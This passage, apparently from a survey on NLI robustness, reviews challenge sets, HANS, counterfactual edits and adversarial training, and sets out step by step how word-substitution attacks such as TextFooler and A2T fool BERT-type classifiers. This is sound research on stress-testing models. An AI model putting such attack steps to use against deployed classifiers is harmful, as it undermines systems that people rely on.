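The robustness gain is the rise in accuracy on a set of difficult examples, forgetting is any fall in accuracy on ordinary ones, and cost is the share of the example budget used. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much forgetting and cost count. All the chosen clusters share a single reward, so if five help and one does harm, the network needs several rounds of retraining to learn which one is harmful.

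The reported gains are the same as those of *VAULT* to two decimal places, on all three datasets and at every mixing ratio. Two different methods would hardly ever produce identical results, so the newer paper most likely reuses the older ones. The experiments that remove one part of the method at a time point the same way. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Version | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI | Same scores in *VAULT* |
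|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 | yes |
| Clusters chosen at random | 89.70 | 76.50 | 66.20 | no |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02 | 78.45 | 69.68 | no |
| No clusters | 90.85 | 78.20 | 69.10 | no |
| No failure filter | 89.15 | 76.90 | 66.50 | no |
| No judges | 91.68 | 78.91 | 70.02 | yes |
| No retrieved examples | 88.18 | 76.27 | 67.87 | yes |
| No original data | 90.54 | 79.12 | 69.21 | yes |

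In this table, replacing the bandit with a simpler rule lowers SNLI accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points. But *VAULT* reported 92.60% without a bandit or clusters, so the results are not good evidence that learning which failures to use improves accuracy. The paraphrase baseline from the earlier section is also inconsistent. RoBERTa-base scores 84.7% on SNLI with paraphrases in one table and 90.7% in another, so it is unclear whether the paraphrases helped or hurt.

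The row without the failure filter would be the most direct test of whether it matters that the model fails on the training examples. If the reported numbers are right, the filter adds 3.5 points on SNLI, 4.1 on ANLI and 5.5 on MultiNLI, so about 12 of the 17 points gained on MultiNLI do not depend on selecting failures. Because the other rows have problems, this comparison is worth repeating before a developer relies on it.

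Kazoom and colleagues also prove that training a model on examples it fails on reduces its reliance on shortcuts. The proof assumes that these examples, on average, do not strengthen that reliance, which is most of the conclusion. The hypothesis-only results on ANLI cast doubt on this assumption, since such examples can contain shortcuts of their own.

### Accuracy gains and flips

The machine-written examples are separate hypotheses, not pairs of equivalent ones, and neither *VAULT* nor its successor reports a flip rate.

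Accuracy does set an upper limit on the flip rate. A model that is 92.6% accurate on both the original and reworded versions of a test errs on 7.4% of each. Its answers can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so the flip rate is at most 14.8%. At 88.5% accuracy, the limit is 23%. Both limits are well above RoBERTa's 8% flip rate on PaRTE, so even a real gain in accuracy wouldn't guarantee fewer flips.

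## Do the gains reach new examples of the same phenomenon?

A model trained on challenge examples usually does better on other examples of the same kind. But developers often split one collection at random into training and test sets, so a higher score may mean only that the model has learned the quirks of that collection.

### Why a random split is weak evidence

Programs generate many challenge sets from templates, which are sentences with blanks to fill from lists of words. A template with four blanks and six possible fillers for each produces 6⁴ = 1,296 sentences, and each differs from 20 others in a single blank. If a developer moves a random fifth of the sentences to the test set, the chance that all 20 near-copies of a given test sentence go there too is about 0.2²⁰, which is effectively zero. The training set therefore contains a near-copy of every test sentence, usually with the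 same label.

A random split also leaves any cue to the label in both the training and test examples. For example, the three rules about "more than" and "less than" that solve 82% of the numerical stress test work about as well on any random part of it.

Scores on such tests can be too high to be informative. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports results for models trained on the training set of ScoNe-NLI, a negation test. BERT-large scored between 93.5% and 98.5% on the test's six parts, and RoBERTa-large scored at least 97.5%. The researchers found that this left little room for comparing methods, so they fine-tuned on SNLI instead.

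A stricter split keeps some property of the test sentences out of the training data:

| What is new in the test | Training example | Test example | What the model can't rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | She lent him a book | She sold him a car | remembered words |
| Template | She lent him a book | The bank lent the town money for a bridge | remembered sentence frames |
| Structure | She lent him a book | The neighbor who moved in last spring finally lent him the ladder she had promised | fixed word positions |
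| Number range | more than 35 people | more than 240 people | remembered pairs of numbers |

### Rewordings and numbers under stricter splits

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (*Diversify Your Datasets*, 2019) used splits like these to extend the inoculation method. They studied dative alternation, a kind of paraphrase in which "I baked him a cake" becomes "I baked a cake for him", and number comparisons with "more than" and "less than".

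They turned premises from MultiNLI into 58 templates and paid crowd workers to fill the blanks. A program then wrote the hypotheses. One premise says that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land. It entails that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and that they have promised to lend some of their land. The contradiction leaves out the land and says that the allies have promised "to lend Italy", which makes Italy the thing being lent. A numerical premise says that a marriage lasted more than 7 years. It entails that the marriage lasted more than 2 years, contradicts the hypothesis that it lasted less than 5, and is neutral towards the hypothesis that it lasted 8.

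A BERT model trained only on MultiNLI had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Dative alternation | 99.9 | none in test | 2.3 | 50.8 |
| Number comparison | 50.3 | 1.7 | 55.3 | 39.8 |

On the dative test, BERT labeled nearly everything "entailment", as a model would if it relied on shared words.

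Rozen and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, but kept the test templates out of the training set. With 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradictions rose to about 90%, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 2 points. BERT needed about 10,000 examples with numbers to do well on them and was nearly perfect after 100,000, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5 points. By the logic of plain inoculation, both improvements suggest that MultiNLI lacked examples of these phenomena and that BERT could learn them.

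The stricter splits confirmed this only in part. BERT handled dative verbs missing from its training data about as well as those it had seen. Sentence structure mattered more. On complex sentences (more than 25 words), a model trained on simple sentences (fewer than 16 words) did worse than one trained on complex sentences. On simple test sentences, the type of training sentence made little difference. A developer who wants a model to handle this rewording therefore needs complex training sentences more than a wide range of verbs.

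A shortcut may partly explain the good result on new verbs. "The allies have promised to lend Italy" is an odd hypothesis because people don't lend countries, so a model could reject it without reading the premise. The same shortcut would work with "sell" or "offer". Rozen and colleagues did not test a model that saw only the hypothesis.

The pattern was reversed for numbers. After 3,000 examples, accuracy differed by at most 3.2 points between test sentences that were more complex than the training sentences and those that were simpler. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model uses only a local phrase such as "more than 7", so the rest of the sentence hardly matters. But when they trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. Training and testing used the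 same templates, so the new numbers were the main difficulty.

An accuracy just under 70% may mean that BERT could not rank the new numbers at all, because the phrases reveal much of the answer. The table shows the correct label for each combination, where *n* is the number in the hypothesis:

| Premise | Hypothesis "*n*" | Hypothesis "more than *n*" | Hypothesis "less than *n*" |
|---|---|---|---|
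| "7" | contradiction | entailment if *n* is smaller, contradiction if larger | contradiction if *n* is smaller, entailment if larger |
| "more than 7" | contradiction if *n* is smaller, neutral if larger | entailment if *n* is smaller, neutral if larger | contradiction if *n* is smaller, neutral if larger |
| "less than 7" | neutral if *n* is smaller, contradiction if larger | neutral if *n* is smaller, contradiction if larger | neutral if *n* is smaller, entailment if larger |

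The table contains 4 entailment cases, 6 neutral cases and 8 contradictions. Rozen and colleagues generated as many entailment and neutral cases but 12 contradictions, so the four missing from the table probably use the same number twice. If the three labels are equally common, and each case is equally common within its label, a model that picks the most likely label for each pair of phrases is right 22/36 (61%) of the time without determining which number is larger. If it also detects when the two numbers are identical, it is right 26/36 (72%) of the time.

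Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers, the opposite of the diagnosis from plain inoculation. They suspect that it mostly memorized pairs. This is plausible for the narrow range, since the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, and each would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples. Memorization can't fully explain the nearly perfect score in the first experiment, where the numbers from 2 to 999 form almost a million pairs and 100,000 examples can cover only about a tenth of them. BERT may instead have learned roughly how large each number is, which would help with new pairs but not with new numbers. If so, a developer could train on the numbers likely to appear in a product's inputs, but this would take many examples and wouldn't help with numbers outside that range.

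### Leaving out whole types of sentence

HANS, the word-overlap test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, has 30 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 examples of each. In half of the types the premise entails the hypothesis, and in the other half it does not. They target three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made of its words.
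- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken string of its words.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

Training on MultiNLI encourages all three shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that go against it. On HANS, BERT trained on MultiNLI got at least 95% of the entailed pairs right for each shortcut, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, and linguists scored 97%.

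The researchers then added 30,000 new examples of the same 30 types to MultiNLI. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This is a random split in all but name, because the new examples came from the same templates and vocabulary as the test. To find out whether the model had simply memorized the templates, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* also reports five experiments that each left six types out of the training data and tested the model on those six. For BERT, some of the accuracies in per cent were:

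| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | MultiNLI only | With the other types added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | no | 0 | 100 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | no | 1 | 93 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | no | 8 | 84 |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager | The lawyers advised the manager | yes | 100 | 96 |
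| The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | no | 2 | 10 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | no | 50 | 100 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors | The banker ran | yes | 100 | 3 |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | no | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | yes | 100 | 0 |

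The gains reached the adverbs, since BERT learned to tell "probably" from "certainly" without training on either type. It gave the label "not entailed" to almost all sentences with "unless" or "because". That label is right for "unless" and wrong for "because", so BERT's success on "unless" doesn't show that it learned to tell the two apart.

BERT failed on passives whichever of the two types was left out of the added data, because the remaining passives all had the same label. It apparently learned to give that label to every passive, and so got every example of the missing type wrong.

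Average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 types that are not entailed, but fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 entailed types. Overall, BERT's accuracy on types it had not trained on rose from 55% to 64%, compared with 100% when it had trained on all of them. The results for individual types are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and the later experiment with 100 copies of BERT showed that accuracy on HANS can vary widely between runs.

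The researchers also tested BERT on comparisons from another dataset, since HANS contains none. For example, BERT had to decide whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the reverse. Training on all 30 types raised accuracy on the pairs that are not entailed from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. This difference may exist because most HANS sentences are short. It also fits the dative results, where BERT had trouble going from simple sentences to complex ones.

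### A few hundred swapped sentences

The HANS-like training data was about 8% the size of MultiNLI. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples and only one kind of edit. They wanted to know whether BERT lacks knowledge of grammar or has it but never learned from MultiNLI to use it for inference. If BERT has the knowledge, a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

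Their best method took a sentence from MultiNLI as the premise and swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labeled "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each amount. Some labels were wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. Accuracy on MultiNLI still stayed at 84%.

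On HANS, 101 pairs raised accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 19% to 53%, and 405 pairs raised it to 100%. HANS uses different words and simpler sentences, so this is already a stricter test than a random split. The table shows the effect of 1,215 pairs on other constructions, in per cent. The last two columns average the entailed and not-entailed pairs:

| Construction | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Average, before | Average, after |
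|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 | 66 | 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 | 64 | 73.5 |
| Passives | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 | 50.5 | 40 |
| All subsequence types | 5 | 23 | 99 | 85 | 52 | 54 |
| All constituent types | 13 | 18 | 99 | 97 | 56 | 57.5 |

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses are substantial. For example, BERT learned that if a judge behind a manager saw some doctors, it doesn't follow that the doctors saw the manager, and it still accepted most of the entailed pairs. But with passives, BERT rejected more pairs whether or not rejection was right, and its average accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. If Min and colleagues had reported only the non-entailed pairs, the result for passives would look like a small improvement.

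Training on passives themselves worked even worse. After training on 1,215 passive examples, accuracy on passives that are not entailed was 1%, compared with 13% after training on the same number of swaps. Min and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to attend to word order only when "by" is present. That could explain why passive training carried over poorly to other constructions, but not why it failed on passives. They also suggest that BERT may have learned too little about passives in its original training for a small set of examples to help. Training on randomly shuffled sentences didn't help significantly either, so the gains from swapping came from the grammar of the examples and not just from unusual word order.

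Part of the improvement on HANS is possible without any new examples. Min and colleagues' swaps raised BERT's overall score from 57% to between 60% and 63%. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained the same size of BERT on MultiNLI alone and got 54% with standard software but an average of 69% over 16 runs with their own. They found that longer fine-tuning and larger models both help, with RoBERTa-large reaching about 80%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses three passes through the data, following Min and colleagues, but notes that training for more than 10 passes significantly improves HANS scores. This may be because models learn the few HANS-like examples in MultiNLI late in training, an explanation Bhargava and colleagues take from earlier research. For a fair comparison, the model without added examples therefore needs just as much training.

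### Negation with new words

A model that learns a rule about "not" should be able to apply it to any pair of words. The experiment by Geiger and colleagues tests this directly, because the replaced nouns in the test set were new. BERT was fine-tuned on 1,002 examples about people, instruments, food, trees and other things, then tested on 200 about dogs, buildings, balls, cars and a few animals. Its accuracy on negated sentences rose from 2.2% to 90.0%.

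This split is strict but fair, because BERT had already learned how the test words are related. Before the extra training, it got 94.4% of such pairs right in sentences without "not". It only had to learn that "not" reverses the direction of entailment. BERT scored 96.7% when it was fine-tuned only on the negated examples, without SNLI, but 62.3% when it also lacked its original training on ordinary text. This suggests that it learned the word relations from ordinary text and the rule about "not" from fine-tuning.

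However, every fine-tuning example contained "not", so a model could succeed by always reversing its usual answer, without checking for the word. Even the simple model that averages word vectors scored 95.5%. BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI, where many entailed hypotheses replace a word with a more general one, so it probably did not reverse its answers everywhere. ESIM's accuracy on SNLI fell to 56.9%, so it may have reversed them more often. Geiger and colleagues did not report the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the matching sentences without "not", which would have shown whether the reversals depended on that word.

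They looked inside BERT for signs of the rule by copying the internal vector for the changed word from one example into another, then checking whether the answer reversed when the two word pairs had opposite relations. In one group of 98 examples, and in three smaller groups, every such exchange had the predicted effect. Groups this large would almost never arise by chance. But the whole dataset has 2,678 examples, so this is evidence that BERT applied the rule to some words, and perhaps not to all.

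Other words reverse entailment too. "Some dog ran" entails "Some animal ran", but "No animal ran" entails "No dog ran". Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, trained three models on some combinations of quantifiers and word replacements and tested them on others. The models did well when the test sentences had nearly the same structure as the training sentences, but their accuracy fell significantly when the structure changed slightly, even though all the words and phrases were familiar. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) reuses this test and also reports lower accuracy when adverbs and prepositional phrases are added. These additions resemble the inserted phrases discussed in earlier sections, so a model can learn a rule of logic and still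 fail to apply it when a sentence contains extra words.

### Newer language models

*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) is the closest repeat with recent language models. It studied constructions, sentence patterns that carry a meaning of their own. In "She hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same pattern of words, but the burying did not make the scholars alive.

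They generated 32,000 NLI examples from templates for eight constructions, and kept every verb in the test sentences for a construction out of its training set. They then tested the models on two hand-written sets, one with the same constructions and one that adds look-alikes such as the sentence about the scholars. GPT-4o got three worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. Accuracy in per cent was:

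| Model | Same constructions, before | Same constructions, after | Look-alikes, before | Look-alikes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 91 | 64 | 65 |

People score 90% on the first set and 83% on the second. Fine-tuning thus helped with sentences written by hand rather than from templates, but hardly taught the models to recognize when a familiar pattern has a different meaning. The training data may be partly responsible. One of the researchers checked 100 examples and judged 94 of the labels correct, but found that many entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise. Models can label such examples correctly by relying on word overlap, the same shortcut that HANS was built to expose.

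Some newer models handle simple negation without special training. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave seven open models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a second statement was true, false or impossible to determine. Given that example, "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" is impossible to determine. Three of the seven models, including Qwen3-8B, scored above 85% on all the tests. The other four scored below 60% when the two statements described different events. A test like the one for BERT can't detect this error, because both sentences always describe the same situation.

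Doan and colleagues also placed two irrelevant statements next to the relevant one. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant statement left the answer unchanged in 98.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 92.1% for the smaller Phi-4 Mini. The sentences were short and followed one pattern, which makes the irrelevant statements easy to recognize.

Worked examples in the prompt are a weaker form of training. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten example sentences, along with the part of each that "not" applies to, then asked it to find that part in new sentences. It was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy the words out, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word, and never when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. The task is not NLI, but if the model had fully learned what "not" applies to, its accuracy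 would presumably vary less with the answer format.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) finds that some language models do only slightly better than chance when comparing numbers in different notations, even though a simple classifier can read each number's size from their internal activity. Training the models to represent number size more clearly improved results by another 3.22% over ordinary fine-tuning. BERT's failure on new ranges might similarly have come from how it used its knowledge of numbers, but Rozen and colleagues did not examine its internal activity, so we can't tell from their experiment.

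HANS is also still a useful test. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 MultiNLI examples, and the best average score on HANS was 61.5%. RoBERTa-large scored much higher with about a hundredth as many parameters as the largest of these models, but it was trained on all of MultiNLI.

### What separates the successes from the failures

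| Study | Training examples | New in the test | Did the gain carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues | dative rewordings | verbs | yes |
| Rozen and colleagues | simple dative sentences | complex sentences | partly |
| Rozen and colleagues | number comparisons | sentence structure | yes, within 3.2 points |
| Rozen and colleagues | numbers from 30 to 49 | other number ranges | no, below 70% |
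| *Right for the Wrong Reasons* | 24 of 30 sentence types | the other six types | partly, from 55% to 64% on average |
| Min and colleagues | swapped subjects and objects | prepositional phrases, relative clauses | yes, to 86% or more |
| Min and colleagues | swapped subjects and objects | passives | no, 40% on average |
| Geiger and colleagues | word replacement under "not" | nouns | yes, 90% |
| Yanaka and colleagues | quantifiers with word replacement | combinations | yes, if the structure was similar |
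| Mackintosh and colleagues | eight constructions | hand-written sentences | partly, by 9 to 14 points |
| Mackintosh and colleagues | eight constructions | look-alike constructions | barely, by 1 to 6 points |

The model had little trouble with words missing from the added training examples as long as it already knew them. BERT had learned from ordinary text that a dog is an animal and which noun is the subject of a verb, so it could learn from a few hundred examples how to use this knowledge to choose a label. Training on the numbers 30 to 49 did not similarly prepare it to rank 240 and 260. Before paying for thousands of examples, a developer can therefore check whether the model has the underlying knowledge, as Geiger and colleagues did with sentences that lacked "not".

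In the experiments on datives, comparisons and quantifiers, models had more trouble with longer and more complex sentences than with new words. Number comparisons were the exception, probably because the relevant words are adjacent. For paraphrases that move phrases around, the training set needs to include the sentence lengths and structures that will appear in use.

The worst results, such as 0% on both kinds of passive, came from training data in which one pattern always had the same label. As with the swapped passives, the remedy is to add examples that look alike but have different labels. For dative rewordings, a developer could pair the premise "She showed the boy her mother" with the hypothesis "She showed the boy to her mother". The hypothesis is an ordinary sentence that uses almost the same words as the premise but has a different meaning, so a model can't reject it just for being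 absurd.

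## Do the gains reach other attacks and datasets?

A model that handles swapped subjects and objects in new sentences may still fail when someone replaces a word with a synonym, or when the text comes from another source. Developers rarely know which changes users or attackers will make, so they need to know whether training on one kind of perturbation helps against other kinds and on unaltered datasets.

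### Training sets against tests

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness by the worst case over a chosen set of perturbations. Slightly simplified, training should find the model parameters θ that minimize

max over ε in Δ of [loss on original text + α × loss on text altered by ε],

where Δ is the set of perturbations and α sets how much the altered text counts. The result depends entirely on what Δ contains. A model with a low loss on every synonym replacement can still have a high loss on inserted phrases.

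A grid shows how far the gains extend. Each row is a model trained on one kind of perturbation, and each column is a test on one kind. The cells where the two kinds match show whether the model learned to handle the perturbation it was trained on, and the other cells measure transfer to different kinds.

The grid also needs a control, because any extra training data can raise accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy on inserted phrases rises from 60% to 66% after training on 5,000 paraphrases. If training on 5,000 ordinary examples instead raises it to 65%, only one of the six points is due to the paraphrasing. *CORE* (2022), which generates edited examples automatically, includes a control that replaces them with the same number of ordinary examples.

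### Word substitution

The best-known attack on NLI models by word substitution is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the model's label probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and see how much the probability of the correct label falls. Words that cause a large fall are important.
2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech.
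3. Discard replacements that change the meaning of the sentence too much, according to a separate similarity model.
4. If a remaining replacement changes the predicted label, stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and move on to the next word.

In one example, the attack changes "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". On SNLI, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words, or about one and a half words in a typical eight-word hypothesis.

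Some of these replacements change the correct label. A premise about a kid in a red hat who is running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Human judges gave the original and altered SNLI examples the same label 85% of the time, and part of the other 15% is ordinary disagreement about SNLI labels. Wrong labels therefore can't explain a fall to 4%, but they matter if the altered examples become training data.

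Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on the SNLI training set, added the examples that fooled BERT to the training data with their original labels, and retrained it from scratch. When they attacked the new model with TextFooler, its accuracy was 8.3%, compared with 4.0% before, so retraining recovered only about 5% of the accuracy that the attack removed. The gain should be largest in this test because it used the same attack as the training.

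*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) reports much better results against its own attack, A2T, and also tests other attacks. A2T resembles TextFooler but has stricter limits on changes in meaning. It also ranks all the words in one step, using the gradient of the loss, which makes it fast enough to run repeatedly during training. The model makes one ordinary pass through the data, then three more. Before each of these three, A2T attacks the current model until it has produced enough altered examples to equal a fifth of the training set.

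They also trained models on a variant, A2T-MLM, which asks BERT to suggest a word that fits the context. Such a word can fit well and still mean something else, as when "guitar" becomes "drum". As a control, they trained models on about the same number of back-translated sentences. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT on SNLI, in per cent:

| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on A2T | Trained on A2T-MLM | Trained on back-translations |
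|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 53.3 | 15.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| A2T-MLM | 77.9 | 76.7 | 37.1 | 77.3 |
| TextFooler | 97.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 | not tested |
| BAE | 76.7 | 75.9 | 60.9 | not tested |
| PWWS | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | not tested |
| PSO | 92.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 | not tested |

Training on A2T or A2T-MLM lowered the success rate of the same attack by about 40 points. The only large gain against a different attack was 16 points against BAE after training on A2T-MLM, and both of those attacks get their replacements from BERT. In the other cases the success rate fell by 1 to 6 points. As Yoo and Qi stress, their training helped against unfamiliar attacks in nearly all their comparisons, but on SNLI TextFooler still fooled the retrained model more than nine times out of ten.

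The gains carried over to other attacks better in sentiment analysis than in NLI. On film reviews, training on A2T examples cut the success rate of PSO from 43.8% to 16.5% and that of TextFooler from 85.0% to 66.0%. NLI models may be harder to protect because the label of a pair can depend on one word, whereas a long review contains many clues to the writer's opinion.

The last column is also evidence about paraphrase training, because back-translated sentences are paraphrases. Training on them lowered the success rate of A2T, which replaces words with synonyms, by only 5 points for BERT and not at all for RoBERTa (48.4% before, 48.6% after). Training on freer paraphrases therefore hardly helped against synonym replacement, which is about the simplest kind of paraphrase.

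A2T made little difference to accuracy on unaltered data. BERT's accuracy went from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 73.3% to 73.8% on MultiNLI, which it had not trained on. Training on A2T-MLM lowered both accuracies by 2.4 points, and RoBERTa's fell slightly more. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the words BERT suggests change a sentence's meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels.

Other training methods had similarly narrow effects. ANLI improved RoBERTa's handling of numbers but not of appended phrases, and TUNAS helped less with real sentences than with meaningless strings.

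### Old attacks and fresh ones

A cheaper way to test a retrained model is to save the examples that fooled the old model and see how many the new one gets right. Yoo and Qi did this as well, with 1,000 saved examples for each attack. The old model scores zero on them by construction. The table compares the two tests for BERT trained on A2T, in per cent, leaving out A2T itself:

| Attack | Saved examples answered correctly | Fresh attacks that failed |
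|---|---|---|
| A2T-MLM | 47.1 | 23.3 |
| BAE | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| TextFooler | 42.0 | 7.8 |
| PSO | 41.7 | 10.9 |
| PWWS | 39.8 | 2.5 |

Fresh attacks failed only 7.8% of the time, even though the score on TextFooler's examples rose from 0% to 42%. The last column slightly overstates the improvement because it includes examples on which the attack had also failed against the old model.

The saved examples are easy because the attack stops as soon as the old model's label changes, which leaves most of them only just on the wrong side of that model's boundary between labels. Any retraining moves the boundary slightly and puts some of them back on the right side. A fresh attack keeps replacing words until the new model's label changes, as a real attacker would.

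Even models without robustness training can classify many saved adversarial examples correctly. Jin and colleagues took the SNLI examples that had fooled BERT and gave them to InferSent and ESIM, two older and less accurate models. InferSent got 58.2% right and ESIM 54.6%. The settings of the two studies differ, but a score of 42% on saved examples is not evidence that a model has become robust.

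A fresh attack can miss weaknesses too. If each word of an eight-word hypothesis has 50 replacements, there are 51⁸ − 1, or about 46 trillion, altered versions, but TextFooler queried BERT only about 60 times per SNLI example. Its success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of examples for which some combination of synonyms could change BERT's prediction.

### Edits that change the label

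The attacks so far try to keep the correct label. Another approach is to make a small edit that changes it, so that the model learns which part of the sentence determines the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. For example, for a premise about students in a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field".

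Each original pair got four edited versions, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis, to cover both of the other labels. The original hypothesis therefore appears three times, once with each label, and a model can't predict its label without reading the premise. From 1,666 original pairs this gave about 8,300 examples. BERT's accuracy in per cent was:

| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
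|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| The same pairs with their edits (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| All of SNLI | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the edited data instead of the same amount of ordinary data raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered accuracy on SNLI by 4 points. It also gave higher accuracy on edited premises than training on all of SNLI, which is about 60 times larger. The edited data removed much of the hypothesis-only shortcut. A BiLSTM given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on the ordinary pairs but 44.0% after training on the edited ones.

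These NLI tests contain the same kinds of edit as the training data, but Kaushik and colleagues tested sentiment models on unfamiliar data and found that training on edited reviews helped. BERT trained on original and edited film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of film reviews, all original. It also did better on Twitter posts and restaurant reviews.

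The benefit did not extend to NLI. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 edited and original examples, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, or on the 1,700 original pairs alone. Each round of training had 20 runs. On MultiNLI, models trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the 1,700 pairs, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

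On the stress test that appends "and false is not true", training on the edited data gave worse results than either alternative. One alternative was training on only the 1,700 pairs that the edited data contains, so adding thousands of edited examples made the model more vulnerable to an irrelevant phrase.

Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the edited dataset. It had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary dataset of the same size, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original. They also cite evidence that editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, in which case editing doesn't save money either.

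Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the range of edits matters as well as the range of words. Suppose the premise is "Two children are eating pizza", and a worker turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because only the verb changes along with the label, the model learns to rely on the verb and ignore the rest. It may then miss a contradiction created by changing "two children" to "three children".

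They tested this with a grid. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind: replacing individual words, inserting words, or replacing short phrases. The control was 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, was:

| Kind of edit in the test | Ordinary SNLI | Trained on replaced words | Trained on insertions | Trained on replaced phrases |
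|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantities | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words or on insertions raised accuracy on the same kind of edit by more than 4 points over the control. On the other five kinds, accuracy averaged 5 points below the control after training on replaced words and 6 points below after training on insertions. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest category, gave about the same overall accuracy as training on ordinary data.

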